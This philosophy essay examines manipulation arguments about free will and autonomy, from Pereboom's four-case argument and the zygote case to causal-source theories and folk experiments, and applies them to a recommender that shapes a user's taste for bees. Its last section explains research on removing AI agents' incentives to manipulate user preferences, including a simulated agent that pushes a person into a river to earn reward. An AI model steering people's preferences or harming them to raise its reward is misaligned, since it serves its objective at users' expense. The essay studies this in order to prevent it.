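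McKenna replies to Pereboom by taking the four cases in reverse order. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse, gratitude and pride like anybody else. The dispute is about whether such a man is responsible, so a fair-minded person should begin undecided about him. Pereboom holds that there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases. McKenna concludes that the same person should therefore also be undecided about the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate with a button.

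Suppose an undecided person is 95 per cent sure that the Plum with the button isn't responsible, and 50 per cent sure that the ordinary Plum isn't. If she accepts that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she has to give both the same figure. The no-difference premise doesn't determine whether that figure should be 95, 50 or something in between.

Pereboom answers that she should move towards the clearer case. Someone who is undecided but still inquiring should welcome an analogy like the button, in which her reactions are stronger. She would remain as undecided as before only if she had decided in advance that nothing could settle the question. McKenna accepts that the button should move her some of the way, but not the whole way, because other cases support the opposite conclusion. He describes a woman called Ann (not Mele's industrious philosopher), whose early childhood was shaped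 by a parent's slow death during the brutal early days of chemotherapy. Ann came to think that nobody should waste life. She sees what happened to her as a source of her freedom, and most people would agree.

Pereboom admits that Ann's case counts against him, though he thinks we can celebrate what she has made of her life without holding her responsible for it. McKenna wants philosophers to give our reactions to people like Ann more weight than our reactions to remote-controlled professors. One reason he has given is that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices, so they are a poor guide in contexts extremely different from ordinary ones.

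McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that the Plum with the button lacks responsibility. He doesn't claim to have shown that this Plum is responsible. He thinks the weaker claim is enough, since Pereboom is the one offering an argument, but it will not satisfy someone who wanted to know whether Plum is responsible.

Other philosophers try to explain away the reaction that Plum isn't responsible. Perhaps we blame the manipulator and wrongly infer that the victim isn't to blame. But the reaction doesn't seem to depend on blaming the manipulator, since Mele suggests we could suppose that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not to blame for anything. The reaction may also arise because it feels wrong for the manipulator to blame the victim. Diana could hardly reproach Ernie for doing as she planned, but that might be because she lacks the standing to blame him, not because he is innocent. Likewise,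 the platform couldn't fairly reproach Piet about the school trip, but his daughter could.

The most useful suggestion for autonomy comes from Fischer, who argued in 2017, as De Marco and Cyr report, that our reactions to manipulated people track whether they are autonomous, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, Beth could be responsible for neglecting her friends to stay at the office even though her devotion to philosophy isn't her own. Someone could then take the hard line about responsibility and still hold a historical theory of autonomy, and manipulation cases that have failed to settle the free will debate would still be good evidence about autonomy. Frankfurt would disagree, because he held that when someone chooses in order to gain a benefit or avoid an injury, even the autonomy of the choice doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions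 that led to it.

### Another agent's intention, or the victim's capacities

Fischer's reply to Pereboom is, at least at first, a soft-line reply. Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer gives different verdicts on the first two Plums. The Plum manipulated by pressing a button isn't responsible, because the mechanism he acts from isn't his own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The programmed Plum can be responsible, because the intentional causation is confined to the beginning of his life. Pereboom concedes that he had neglected the ownership condition and focused on the condition about responding to reasons. Fischer's reply commits him to accepting that people can be responsible for doing exactly what someone designed them to do.

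Soft-liners who can't accept this usually appeal to facts about the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr call these theories manipulator-focused and contrast them with bypassing theories, which depend only on what happened to the victim. Manipulator-focused theories are attractive because they can distinguish Ernie from Bernie, since Diana had plans for Ernie and nobody had plans for Bernie. Philosophers have tried to explain in several ways why this difference matters.

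Gideon Yaffe argues that a manipulator who keeps watch over his victim leaves him fewer possible lives. He imagines a man whom a captor confines from childhood to make him docile, and another whom misfortune confines and conditions in the same way. If the second man began to change, nothing would stop him, but the captor would push his victim back on course. However, a manipulator may die as soon as he finishes, and his victim seems no more responsible as a result. A watcher who never needs to step in also doesn't seem to make the person he watches any less responsible.

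Robyn Repko Waller instead requires that the manipulator actually intervene, with an effective intention that the person do the act. This condition applies to Ernie no matter who dies before he acts, but it also applies to too many other people. If a friend tells Carl that he is cranky and should eat a chocolate bar, and he does, Waller's theory implies that Carl deserves a little less blame for breaking his diet. The theory also gives no basis for saying that Ernie's excuse is better than Carl's.

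Eric Christian Barnes thinks that to be fully free a person must be able, in some nearby possible situation, to act in a way that nobody in his community has communicated to him. Barnes intends this condition to rule out Ernie being fully free, but it is unclear how Diana could communicate anything by making a zygote. Marcela Herdova says that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists typical signs that one person is another's tool, such as that the other person covertly ensures what he does and has an interest in his doing it.

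All these theories have trouble when the same change happens without a suitable intention. When the electromagnetic storm gives Natalie a killer's values, there is no manipulator, so these theories give no reason to excuse her. De Marco and Cyr add stories in which a manipulator exists but the result is an accident. In one, Sally kills George as the psychologists planned, and then kills another neighbour, Henry, because he saw her dispose of the body. The psychologists neither foresaw nor intended Henry's death. In another, they have the wrong address and alter Sally instead of the woman they meant to alter. It is hard to believe that Sally is more responsible for a killing because the psychologists failed to foresee it or altered the wrong woman.

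Defenders of manipulator-focused theories often accept that Natalie is responsible, but their theories still seem better suited to judging the manipulator than the victim. In Piet's case, the company wanted him to keep watching. If nobody there wanted him to like bees, then on Waller's theory he has no excuse for his spending on beehives, because nobody intended it. If a manager had wanted more beekeepers, Piet would have had an excuse, although the clips and their effect on him would have been the same.

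Bypassing theorists have the opposite strengths, as the table shows. It lists what each position implies about whether each person is wholly or partly excused, assuming all four live in a determined world.

| | Sally: psychologists overwrite her values | Natalie: a storm does the same | Ernie: Diana designs him | Bernie: an ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's structural account | not excused | not excused | not excused | not excused |
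| Bypassing theories | excused | excused | not excused | not excused |
| Manipulator-focused theories | excused | not excused | excused | not excused |
| Pereboom | excused | excused | excused | excused |

Someone who wants to excuse everyone except Bernie would have to combine the two soft-line approaches and explain what a storm and a goddess have in common that an ordinary upbringing lacks. Deery and Nahmias's theory of causal sources is one attempt at something like this.

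Xiaofei Liu, who favours a manipulator-focused theory, argues that cases without a manipulator are a problem for the bypassing theorist. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets out the argument and replies to it. In Liu's case, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals shape his character and prompt particular thoughts, but he thinks like an ordinary person and meets the compatibilist conditions. One day, under their influence, he kills White. Liu argues that if the signals excuse Plum, then ordinary causes must excuse everyone in a determined world, so compatibilism is false. If the signals don't excuse him, they wouldn't excuse him if a manipulator sent them either, so the bypassing theorist has to take the hard line.

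De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly overturn values that had ruled out killing, Plum is like Sally and unlike most people in a determined world. If they only prompt him, as a friend's provoking remark might, he is responsible, and he would be just as responsible if a person had sent them. Calling him responsible in that case is hardly a hard-line reply. For signals of middling strength, De Marco suggests that responsibility may be reduced without disappearing.

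De Marco also considers a lifetime of weak signals, the closest of these cases to Piet's four months of clips. He doubts that the signals would excuse Plum, since they may be no different from everyday marketing and product design. This seems right as long as the signals push in different directions. If they all push the same way, many slight changes could eventually make a gentle man as ruthless as Chuck without anyone overwriting his values overnight. Mele's condition requires a sudden transformation, so it doesn't cover this man. A bypassing theorist could drop that requirement, but would then have to explain how this man differs from one hardened by age and bad company.

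### Whether the button leaves Plum an agent at all

Another soft-line reply avoids questions about values. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum in the button case doesn't intentionally decide to kill White, so there is no intentional decision that could be free or unfree.

Buckareff starts from the common view that an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire has caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance.

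A causal chain can also be deviant because it passes through another person's decisions. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the matching movements. The man's body moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks Plum is in the same position. Plum starts the process by intending to make up his mind about White, but the neuroscientists guide it, intervening to guarantee what he decides. The ordinary Plum guides his own deliberation, whether or not determinism is true, so the no-difference premise fails.

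Pereboom answers objections of this kind by arguing that someone can become more selfish for a while after hearing that the home team has lost, and still be an agent. Buckareff replies that the disappointed fan is responding to something in his surroundings, and that nobody is using the news to guarantee a particular decision.

One doubt about Buckareff's argument is that it may depend on when the neuroscientists intervene. In Pereboom's recent versions, they press the button just before Plum starts to reason. If they then leave him alone, he seems to guide his own reasoning, just as Sally guides hers on the morning after her transformation. The argument works better if they intervene once Plum has begun to decide, which is how Buckareff describes the case when he compares it with Peacocke's. Another doubt comes from Pereboom's claim that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that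 came into being spontaneously had manipulated him. Buckareff treats a device as a manipulator's proxy when it carries out its designer's intentions, but this machine has no designer.

Buckareff's claim covers only the button case. He leaves open the program and training cases and the zygote argument, and finds McKenna's hard-line reply to them attractive. He suspects that Pereboom's argument gets its intuitive force from the button case, though he grants that Pereboom could start his series with the program case instead. Buckareff's argument is also of little use to a historical theorist, because it concerns control over a single decision, not the origin of a lasting taste.

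### Which pasts matter

The zygote argument shows only that three claims can't all be true: that Ernie isn't responsible, that Bernie is, and that no relevant difference separates them. Pereboom denies that Bernie is responsible. He thinks any determined past rules out responsibility, so the differences between such pasts don't affect it. He could still treat Ruth's taste as more autonomous than Piet's, since he rejects only the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame or praise. Frankfurt holds that Ernie and Sally are both responsible, so for him a person's past doesn't affect responsibility. A historical compatibilist holds Ernie responsible but excuses Sally, which can look like a convenient compromise.

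There is some evidence that it is more than that. If determinism were what troubled us about these victims, the trouble should go away when we remove it. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's in which manipulators change a sweet woman called Paru much as Sally's manipulators changed her, but in a world that is not deterministic. Until the last moment, Paru could choose to kill one neighbour, choose to kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and she still doesn't seem responsible. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed indeterministic case about a designed person like Ernie. They think it is difficult to write one in which the victim seems not to be responsible but meets the conditions usually set by philosophers who think free will requires indeterminism.

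Our reaction to Sally persists when we let chance into the story, but our reaction to Ernie seems to weaken. The simplest explanation is that we are troubled by what the psychologists did to Sally, but in Ernie's case by the fact that everything was settled before he was born. This favours the view that only some pasts matter, though not conclusively. It relies on reactions to a few invented stories, and an incompatibilist can say that Sally has two excuses where Ernie has one.

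On that view, Piet's love of bees isn't objectionable just because something outside him caused it or a well-informed observer could have predicted it. In a determined world, both would be true of Ruth's as well. The involvement of the platform's system isn't enough either, since it chose her videos too. The only remaining objection is the bypassing, and even bypassing theorists don't think that is always enough.

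## Finding the source of an act by testing causal links

Bypassing theorists look at what an influence did to the person. Another approach is to look at how firmly the influence fixed the result. Everyone's acts have outside causes, but Diana seems to control what Ernie does in a way that the weather on his tenth birthday doesn't. In 2017 the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias tried to make this idea precise with the kind of causal modelling used in the beekeepers' graph. They wanted a soft-line reply to manipulation arguments that incompatibilists couldn't easily avoid by changing the story.

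### Danny and Manny

Deery and Nahmias adapt Mele's story about the goddess Diana. Danny's parents conceived him in 1986 in the usual way. Thirty years later, on a deserted street, he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID. He sees good reasons to keep the money and good reasons to return it, thinks for a while, and keeps it. His universe is deterministic. Manny's life follows the same course, except that Diana assembled his zygote so that he would keep the money.

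The analysis starts from interventionism, the view that one variable causes another if setting the first by hand would change the second. If we set Danny's decision to "return the wallet", he returns it, so his decision is a cause of what he does. The same is true of Manny's. To find a difference between the two men, Deery and Nahmias compare the strength of causal links. On their definition, one cause has a stronger link to an effect than another cause has if it does better in two respects, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call reliability and stability:

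1. Reliability: with the background conditions held fixed, the link predicts the effect under a wider range of interventions on the cause.
2. Stability: the link predicts the effect across a wider range of relevant changes to the background conditions.

Some causal links are more reliable or stable than others. If a world-class darts player decides to aim at the bullseye instead of the triple twenty, the dart lands in the bullseye. Her decisions are reliable causes of where the dart lands, while most people's are not. Shooting someone in the heart is a more stable cause of death than shooting him in the leg, because the leg wound may not kill him if a doctor is nearby.

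The causal source of an act is whichever of its causes has the strongest link to it. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person is free and responsible only if the source of her act lies in her own psychology, meaning the capacities that compatibilists usually consider enough for freedom. In places they say more cautiously that if the source lies elsewhere, her responsibility may be reduced rather than removed.

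Danny meets this condition. He would keep the money in rain or snow, whether the wallet was black or brown. A police officer coming round the corner would stop him, so the link between his decision and the theft isn't perfectly stable, but no earlier cause has a more stable one. The state of the world in 1986 did guarantee the theft, but if we change a few details of the next thirty years, the same conception may lead to a man who returns the wallet or never walks down that street.

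Manny's decision has the same link to his theft as Danny's has to his, and the police officer would stop him too. But the link between Diana's decision and Manny's theft holds in more circumstances. Suppose that Manny has just decided to keep the money when his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks off. He couldn't have planned for a message he didn't know was coming. Diana would have foreseen it and made the zygote a little differently so that he still stole the money. Since she would have secured the theft in almost any circumstances, its source is her decision, not his.

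Diana's link to the theft is more stable than Manny's, but Deery and Nahmias accept that the two are equally reliable causes. Their definition requires the stronger link to do better in both respects, so taken literally it doesn't rank her link above his. This is easily fixed by also counting a link as stronger if it does better in one respect and ties in the other. It is much harder to say how to rank two links when each does better in one respect.

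### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick describe a case of this kind. A mafia boss decides to have an enemy killed and hires an assassin, who decides to poison the man's dinner on a Thursday evening and does so. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause of the murder. The boss can decide only whether to hire someone, and whom, while the assassin can choose the method, the day and the hour, and many of her possible choices would each predict a murder. The boss's decision is the more stable cause. If the assassin were killing for fun, then rain, a cold or her favourite film on television might keep her at home. Because the boss has hired her, she goes out anyway, and if she fails he can hire somebody else.

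The definition doesn't tell us how to weigh reliability against stability, so it doesn't tell us whose decision is the source. Tierney and Glick argue that every way of filling the gap leads either to implausible verdicts about responsibility or to the loss of the reply to the manipulation argument:

- If a source must be both the most reliable and the most stable cause, the murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for it.
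- If either is enough, both of them are sources, which sounds right. But Manny is as reliable a cause of his theft as Diana, so he is a source of it too, and he no longer differs from Danny.
- If reliability takes priority, the boss is off the hook merely because he had fewer details to choose. If stability takes priority, the assassin is off the hook.
- If being a source comes in degrees, the boss and the assassin can both be responsible, one perhaps more than the other. But Manny's decision has the same link to his theft as Danny's has to his, so they are sources to the same degree.

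Prioritizing stability gives the wrong result in some car crashes. Suppose a culpably distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. If the pothole would have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions than his inattention would, the pothole counts as the source of the crash. Yet he is surely to blame. Saying that he is responsible but less so doesn't help either, because the existence of things to crash into doesn't reduce the blame on people who crash into them.

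Deery and Nahmias could say instead that responsibility comes in shares that add up to one, so Diana's large share leaves little for Manny. But several people can be fully responsible for the same act, and experiments suggest that ordinary people don't divide responsibility this way either. Deery and Nahmias could also count the assassin's knowledge of the contract as part of her own psychology. Her decision would then be as stable a cause as the boss's, and more reliable, which would leave the boss with no responsibility. Tierney and Glick add that using a view about responsibility to choose the variables, and then inferring responsibility from the result, is circular or at least uninformative.

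As an objection to a theory of responsibility, this seems to me hard to answer.

More than one person can be to blame for the same act. The objection is weaker if the source of an act tells us only whose project the act was. In that case, if stability takes priority, the murder was the boss's project, although the assassin is fully to blame for carrying it out, and the theft was Diana's project, although Manny may be to blame for it. This fits Fischer's suggestion that our reactions to manipulated people track autonomy rather than responsibility. But this reply doesn't serve Deery and Nahmias's purpose, because they were answering an argument about responsibility.

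### Keeping an outcome on course

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, gives a related account based on stability, in which responsibility comes in degrees. An agent is responsible for an effect if she is its earliest robust cause, through an action that serves her long-term interests. A cause is robust if its effect would still have come about in somewhat different circumstances. People are robust causes because they can keep pursuing a goal when something gets in the way. In an example Usher takes from William James, iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo finds a way over the wall to Juliet.

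A simple feedback loop is enough to produce this pattern. In Usher's computer simulation, a predator always moves towards the current position of its prey, which changes direction at random. The routes varied, but the distance between predator and prey shrank to zero in all twenty plotted runs.

When someone else has this kind of control over a person's goals, her responsibility depends on how far her own control over the act exceeds the other's control over her. This lets Usher distinguish education from indoctrination. Good teaching leaves pupils with a variety of values, because what each pupil values depends on many other things, whereas indoctrination leaves them with the same values, as one would expect if the indoctrinator were a robust cause.

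Surprisingly, Usher takes a hard line on the Diana case. Usher argues that Diana acts only once, on a prediction that holds only for the actual course of events, so she could have done nothing if it had rained on the day of the theft. Tierney and Glick reply that in a world with rain she would have carried out her plan differently from the start. The two sides hold different causes fixed. Rain may well prevent the theft if the cause is the particular zygote she made, but not if it is her decision that Manny should steal. Both are reasonable variables in a causal model, so we have to say which one we mean before we can ask how stable its link to the theft is.

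In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody could have Diana's foresight in a universe with laws like ours. Suppose 5,000 dominoes take 500 seconds to fall and then trip a switch that lights a New Year sign. As the first domino topples, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare in time, because no information travels faster than light. Similarly, even if determinism is true, Diana couldn't know about everything that might affect Manny over thirty years. De Marco and Cyr reply that a manipulator doesn't need perfect prediction, since ordinary people carry out long-term plans and control one another without it.

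Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, sees a deeper difference between Diana and ordinary determinism. Tiny differences can grow into large ones over thirty years, so tracing Danny's theft back to 1986 requires a microscopic description of the world. At that level, the best candidates for deterministic laws work in both directions, so one can derive the past from the present as well as the future from the past. If Danny had decided differently, the microscopic past would have been different too. Determinism therefore doesn't fix an outcome regardless of what Danny does. Diana does fix one for Manny, because if his deliberation had been going to turn out differently, she could have used other motives to get the same theft.

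Danny doesn't cause the past, but Torek claims that a lawful connection to something beyond one's control isn't always a threat. Suppose Alice leaves for work at eight, and two weeks later a certain snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second later, a different snowflake would have blown off. She can't control the snowflakes, but that doesn't mean she can't control when she leaves. An incompatibilist may still feel that the past is different, because it came first and Danny can't do anything about it. Torek thinks this feeling comes from our experience of large-scale events, which really are fixed whatever we do later.

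If responsibility depends on control over the outcome, it should also depend on the manipulator's skill, and De Marco and Cyr use this to argue against Deery and Nahmias. In their example, an inexperienced neurosurgeon tries to turn Nelida, who is as sweet as Sally was, into a killer. He succeeds by luck, and she kills her neighbour Juan. Most of his later patients die. He would have failed with Nelida too if his plan or the circumstances had been slightly different, so her own decision has the stronger link to the killing. On Deery and Nahmias's theory, she can therefore be fully responsible even though Sally is not. It is hard to see why her surgeon's incompetence should make Nelida more responsible. Deery and Nahmias accept verdicts of this kind, partly because they think experiments show that ordinary people would too.

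### Experiments on judgements about manipulated people

The cited studies ask people to read short stories and rate the characters. Chandra Sripada's 2012 study examined which features of manipulation lead readers to call a victim unfree. Its results suggest that readers respond to damage in the victim himself, who acts on corrupted information and in ways that don't fit his deeper self, rather than to his lack of ultimate control over what made him act. This helps compatibilists in general, but doesn't favour a theory that places the source of the act in the manipulator.

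In a five-part study published in 2015, Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw tested the role of the manipulator's intention more directly. Participants read about someone who did wrong in a situation that a third party had brought about. They blamed the wrongdoer less when the third party had created the situation on purpose, although the situation was the same. The third party's intention affected blame through participants' causal judgements, as Deery and Nahmias would expect. However, De Marco and Cyr point out that the difference in blame between intended and accidental results was small, and that nobody in these stories changed character completely, as Sally did.

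*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments. The first confirmed that people hold manipulated agents less responsible, and the other six separated the features of manipulation to see which ones mattered. Judgments of responsibility fell most when the manipulation bypassed the victim's mental states, which fits the bypassing theorists' view better than Deery and Nahmias's. De Marco and Cyr also object to one of the comparisons. In one story, somebody drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill. In the other, a nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and he flips the table and kills the person in front of him because he would rather do that than be scalded. The first story includes an intentional manipulator, but it also involves a much bigger change in the businessman, and either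 difference could explain why people judge the two men differently.

Judgements about causes also depend on the order of events. According to the supplementary material to the 2017 article, people may rate the last event in a chain as more of a cause when the events are independent, and the first event as more of one when it brings about the second. So if readers call Diana the cause of Manny's theft, they may do so partly because she comes first, and not because they have noticed how stable her link to it is.

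More recent evidence concerns a person's history rather than the source of an act. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, conclude from three experiments that ordinary thinking is partly historical, contrary to earlier research. Among people who read a story in which Sally was manipulated, 58 per cent disagreed that she was morally responsible and about 9 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who read it without the manipulation, only 2.9 per cent disagreed. The manipulation had a very large effect, but about a third of those who read about it still held her responsible.

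Results like these can show that philosophers are wrong when they say that everyone shares their reaction to a case. They can also show what people are reacting to, which matters if, for example, an incompatibilist claims that people excuse Sally because determinism troubles them. They can't show that a feature which affects people's judgements ought to affect them. The questions were also mostly about blame and responsibility, so even a unanimous answer wouldn't settle whether Sally's new values are her own.

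### Systems that correct course and systems that act once

A recommendation system doesn't need Diana's foresight, because it can track what a user does and adjust. Suppose a company gives one system the goal of making Piet like bees. When clips of hives bore him, it switches to honey recipes, then to an amusing beekeeper, and keeps adjusting until he likes bees. A second system shows him one batch of bee clips in January and never adjusts. Suppose he ends up with the same taste either way, and neither system gives him anything to think about.

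A bypassing theorist would probably judge the two tastes alike, but Deery and Nahmias's theory distinguishes them. With the correcting system, Piet would have come to like bees in a wide range of circumstances, and if the company had set the target to trains, he would have come to like trains. The system is therefore a stable and reliable cause of his taste, and the source of the taste lies outside him. On Usher's account, too, Piet would be less responsible for acts that come from this taste. With the single batch, his taste depended on accidents such as a dull week at work, and the system was no more in control than Nelida's surgeon was. But a single influence can also be robust if it is strong enough, like the shot to the heart or the psychologists' one night with Sally.

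We can apply this test without deciding whether the correcting system has intentions, since a simulated predator can home in on its prey without any. But it does matter whether the system actually corrected anything. Deery and Nahmias consider a god who would have intervened if things had gone differently but in fact did nothing. He isn't the source of the act, because his inaction didn't cause it. Similarly, being ready to adjust does not make a system the source of a user's taste if it never had to adjust.

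Correcting course isn't always objectionable. A patient teacher tries one explanation after another until her pupil sees why a proof works. She is a very stable cause of his understanding, but it is just as much his own. Usher could reply that the teacher wants her pupils to judge for themselves, so they will form different opinions on questions less settled than a proof. But this reply depends on the teacher's aims and how her pupils reach their opinions, as well as on stability.

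A change to Ruth's case shows how the two theories can disagree. The system offered her arguments on both sides and stopped. If it had kept choosing arguments until she decided in favour of beekeeping, she would still have acquired the taste through her own reasoning, and a bypassing theorist might not object. Yet the system would have been a stable cause of her conclusion, and she could reasonably object on learning that it would have kept going until she said yes.

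The system that Piet actually used had no target concerning bees. It responded to his pauses, and if he had paused at trains, he would probably have come to like trains instead. So the platform may be the source of the hours he spent watching, but it is less clearly the source of his liking for bees in particular, which goes back to a pause of a second or two. That pause was hardly an exercise of self-government. Deery and Nahmias allow that the source of an act may be something nobody planned. If someone walks past a person in need, and the noise of a lawnmower is more strongly linked to her doing so than her own psychology is, they count the noise as the source and suggest that she may be less responsible. Likewise, the source of Piet's taste might be neither his judgement nor anything the company was aiming at.

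Engineers can run tests on a program that philosophers can't run on the goddess in their example. They can change the program's target and see whether users' tastes change to match, and they can run it for people in very different circumstances and see whether they all end up liking the same things. If they do, the program is a robust cause of those tastes, but the engineers would still have to find out whether it works more like the patient teacher or the bee clips.

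## Removing an AI system's incentive to change preferences

An engineer who finds that her program steers people's tastes can also try to change its incentive to do so. Even a system rewarded only for clicks can gain by changing tastes, because users with strong, predictable tastes are easier to please. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the reward for clicks but scoring each action as if it had no effect on the user's preferences.

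Two simpler remedies don't work. Rewarding the system for giving users good preferences would require the designers to decide which preferences people ought to have. Leaving preferences out of the reward isn't enough, because a reward for clicks already does that and still gives the system an incentive to change them.

### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to get a high score, or reward. A state is manipulable if deliberate influence can easily harm it, and subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it. This can be hard because there is no defensible ranking of the state's possible values, as with political views, or because the designers don't trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may also forbid the reward, the agent may be able to tamper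 with it, or the designers may want to leave the matter to somebody else, as judges do when they apply the law and ignore the politics.

The method makes an agent safe only if delicate states are also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

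Farquhar and colleagues tentatively suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. This assumption relies on the capacities that bypassing theorists care about, and it is less plausible when the influences all push the same way, as Piet's clips did. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can prove that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no comparable way to prove that it is stable.

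### Finding the incentive in the graph

The test for an incentive comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which uses a causal graph with two special kinds of variable, the agent's decision and its utility (the quantity it maximises). In Piet's case, the decision is the feed and the utility is the number of clicks. The feed affects clicks both directly and through its effect on his taste.

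Suppose the system shows Piet 100 clips a month and has to choose one of two feeds for two months. He would now click on 10 in 100 bee clips, or on 30 in 100 clips from a mixed feed. A month of bee clips would raise his rate for bees to 60 in 100, while the mixed feed would not change his tastes. Over the two months, the bee feed would get 70 clicks (10, then 60) and the mixed feed would get 60 (30 each month), so a system that maximises clicks would choose the bee feed.

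To find out whether it gains by changing his taste, we keep the bee feed but give Piet the taste he would have had under the mixed feed. The bee feed then earns only 10 clicks a month, or 20 in all. Since the total changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive on his taste. In general, an agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, the expected utility would be different if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

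Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility. No choice of numbers can produce the incentive if there is no such path. If there is one, some choice of numbers will, but the graph doesn't show whether the real numbers do, or how strong the incentive is. The taste Piet had before he joined the platform is not on such a path. The system might get more clicks if that taste had been different, but its decision can't affect it.

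The definition excludes side effects by design. If every optimal policy changes a variable but the change doesn't affect the agent's utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that variable.

### Scoring an action as if tastes had gone their own way

The method of Farquhar and colleagues turns the calculation about Piet's taste into a training objective. They divide the environment into a delicate state Z, such as the user's preferences, and everything else. For each action a that the agent might take, they choose a default action ā for comparison, and assume that the agent will follow some policy π afterwards. An ordinary objective scores the action by U(π, a, Z(a)), the utility when the delicate state develops as a makes it develop. The path-specific objective replaces the last term:

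score of a = U(π, a, Z(ā))

The agent's score counts everything its action achieves except through Z, which develops as it would have under the default action. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus U(π, ā, Z(ā)), the utility of the default action. That utility is the same whichever action the agent takes, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores highest.

If the mixed feed is the default, the bee feed now scores 20 and the mixed feed still scores 60, so the system chooses the mixed feed. The system can still take account of Piet's tastes. If he already clicked on 40 bee clips in 100, the bee feed would score 80 and the system would choose it.

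A designer rarely knows exactly how tastes would develop under a default, so Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways of filling in Z:

- Policy baseline: simulate how the user's preferences would develop if the system followed some default policy, such as choosing clips at random. This requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- State baseline: use a rule for how preferences tend to develop from their present state, without modelling what the system does.
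- Fixed baseline: hold preferences at a recorded value, such as the one at the start. This is reasonable if one expects them to change little.

The default preferences used to score an action must not depend, even indirectly, on that action, or the system will again have an incentive to change preferences. Meeting this condition does not settle whether a default is a neutral standard of comparison.

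An earlier proposal by Everitt and colleagues is a case of the fixed baseline. It would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before earlier posts changed their preferences. One way to do this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

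Penalising a system for changing preferences would instead give it a new incentive to keep them at the baseline, as Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. If a user were about to discover opera on her own, the system might try to prevent it. With a path-specific objective, the system gains nothing by causing or preventing her new interest.

### The barging game and the simulated audience

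Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two small simulations. In the first, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person blocks the short way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The researchers also kept a second tally, which subtracts 11 for barging to reflect what people really want from the agent, and on that tally it scores −1. An agent trained with the fixed baseline always takes the long way and scores 1 on both tallies. It gains nothing from the short way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does.

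The researchers then gave this agent a 10 per cent chance of acting randomly at each step. Sometimes it barged by accident, found the path clear and deliberately took the short way. It earned 1.43 points on average, or 0.9 after the penalty. The researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage, because an agent that refused the short way even after an accident would have scored lower. But the agent also has no reason to be careful near the river, since it loses nothing if it has an accident there.

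The second simulation, which Farquhar and colleagues took from a 2020 paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, is closer to Piet's platform. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step 20 recommenders, each a small neural network, choose articles for a sample of users, who click or don't. Users who click become more loyal and appear in the sample more often. By assumption, every user also becomes slightly more interested in whatever type of article she sees. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best recommenders replace the worst.

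This copying lets recommenders gain by shaping their audience, because those that have made their users loyal and predictable score best and get copied. The researchers therefore applied the path-specific objective to the score used for copying. They treated preferences as delicate but let recommenders gain from increasing loyalty, reasoning that it is acceptable for a service to earn loyalty by being good.

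Every experiment used 100 random seeds. Preferences drifted less from their starting point with all three baselines than with ordinary scoring. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations as its default, did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders predicted clicks about as well as before, loyalty changed about as much, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The remedy in the 2020 paper, which moves recommenders to new groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

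The method slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, because in this simulation seeing a topic always makes a user like it more. An accurate recommender with no incentive to change preferences still changes them faster, because it keeps showing people what they already like. Preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable by the researchers' definition, and removing the incentive can't make the system safe.

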